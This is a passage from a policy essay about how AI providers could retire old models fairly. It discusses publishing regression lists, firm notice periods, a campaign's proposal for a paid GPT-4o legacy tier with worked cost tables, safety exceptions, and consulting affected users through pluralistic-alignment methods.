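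A list of what the new model does worse could show users where to check, which a general announcement can't. A bookkeeper who reads that the model does worse on scanned invoices can test those first. The list is less useful for people whose work doesn't fit any of its categories, and for losses of style that a test can't score.

The provider bears most of the burden. Xu and Wu collected 45,000 answers per model for just three types of test. Competitors will also quote the bad results, which hurts the provider's business. That gives the provider a reason to choose categories in which the new model does well, so it should settle the list of categories before testing and have an outside organization keep some of the questions secret.

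Publishing test results need not delay a release by more than the time the tests take. When an update closes a security hole, the provider can release it first, publish the other results within a few weeks and withhold details that would help attackers. For example, it can disclose that the new version refuses more requests from security researchers, but not how anyone exploited the old one.

### Firm notice

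Longer notice would help people finish projects and test replacements, and it was associated with fewer late migrations in the study of open-source projects. The notice period also has to be firm for people to plan around it. GPT-4o's API users, for example, got only half the general minimum notice.

Giving users notice before retiring a model keeps its computing capacity in use for longer, but doesn't delay the new model's release. If the old model costs $6 million a year to keep ready (an invented figure), extending the notice from 60 days to 180 adds about $2 million. That means higher prices or less capacity for all customers, including those who switched on the first day.

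Keeping old models running through a notice period costs more when releases are more frequent. If OpenAI retired a ChatGPT model every 47 days, the gap between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, and gave each six months' notice, about four models would be awaiting shutdown at any time. A provider could limit the cost by designating one release a year for long support and giving shorter notice for the rest. People who value stability could then choose that release from the start.

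A promised notice period needs a safety exception, but the promise means little if a company can invoke the exception without explanation. A provider that shortens the notice period could name the type of danger at once and publish the evidence after users are safe. It could also restrict only the dangerous function, as OpenAI did when it routed conversations showing signs of acute distress away from GPT-4o. If that works, the notice period can continue.

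### Paying to keep an old version

Campaigners have proposed that people who want an old model should pay for it. #Keep4o Community's *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026) asks for a "Legacy Tier" that would add GPT-4o to an existing subscription for a fee. Users could use up to perhaps 50,000 tokens a day, or 200,000 at a higher price, and OpenAI would never alter the model.

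The proposal counts only one running cost, the computing needed to answer requests. A token limit controls that cost but not the cost of keeping the model ready. The next table adds the two costs together for subscribers who use all of their 50,000 daily tokens for 30 days. It again assumes that readiness costs $6 million a year, and it assumes that computing costs $5 per million tokens, which is another invented figure.

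| Subscribers | Share of readiness cost | Cost of tokens | Monthly fee needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $50.00 | $7.50 | $57.50 |
| 100,000 | $5.00 | $7.50 | $12.50 |
| 500,000 | $1.00 | $7.50 | $8.50 |

The fee depends mostly on how many people would sign up, which the campaign's evidence doesn't establish. The campaign cites a survey of 645 people, in which 95% of those with a health condition or disability who had tried other models said those models couldn't replace GPT-4o. But people who felt strongly were more likely to take part. A provider could measure demand by taking advance orders and running the old model only if enough people committed to paying.

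In the same survey, 65% of respondents with disabilities described GPT-4o as a significant or essential aid. If even some of them are right, a surcharge would fall on people who need the model. It would also exclude those who can't pay. Under Article 19, a paid tier wouldn't remove a consumer's right to leave, because the exception applies only if the old version costs nothing extra.

Charging for the old version can also give the provider a reason to make the standard service worse, because people who can afford it will pay to avoid the change. Amazon's customers paid a third more to keep watching films as they had before. A provider could reduce this incentive by charging no more than the old model costs to run and by giving existing subscribers a free period first.

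The hardest problem is safety. The campaign wants a frozen model and objects to the routing that sent some GPT-4o conversations to other models. In its survey, 97% of former users gave routing as a reason for leaving. Yet routing is one of the few ways to limit a known danger without changing the model. OpenAI could offer GPT-4o with safeguards outside the model, but many of the people who want it might not consider that the same product. If those safeguards can't control a danger, the provider needs the right to close the tier and refund its subscribers.

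### A say for the people affected

These rules leave open who decides which losses are acceptable. A vote of all users might not protect the users who lose out, since the majority may gain slightly from an update that badly harms a few. Research on pluralistic alignment, or building AI for people who disagree, offers other ways to decide.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, when deciding whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) propose training a model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. Both papers are about training a model, but the same ideas can apply to choosing between versions.

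Suppose 90% of users do general work, 10% do specialist work, and each group rates three versions from 0 to 100.

| Version | General users | Specialists | Average over all users | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 80 | 62.0 | 60 |
| Update A | 82 | 20 | 75.8 | 20 |
| Update B | 75 | 70 | 74.5 | 70 |

A provider that maximizes the average releases A, while one that follows Chakraborty and colleagues' principle releases B. Under B, the general users end up seven points worse off than under A, and the specialists 50 points better off. The principle is less attractive when a small gain for a tiny group means a large loss for everyone else. The result also depends on how the provider divides people into groups. If it had counted the bookkeepers as general users, the larger group's average would again have hidden their losses.

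*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes models that users can steer towards different values or perspectives. If one model can serve both the users an update helps and those it leaves worse off, the provider doesn't have to choose between them. This could help with tone and formatting, which users can specify, but it can't restore a skill that the new model has lost.

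To consult users, a provider could invite a random sample of people who use the old model, with extra places for groups that rely on it heavily, and pay them to test the replacement on their own work. This would be more representative than counting posts, which a few very active accounts can dominate. It would take a few weeks and some of the participants' time. People who are affected but don't have an account, such as some patients and employees, would need separate representation.

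The panel shouldn't have a veto over urgent safety fixes, because people who depend on a model may be the least willing to give it up, and people who don't use it may bear part of the harm. A provider that has to act before consulting the panel can still ask it afterwards which lost uses to restore, and whether the replacement is good enough to retire the old version.
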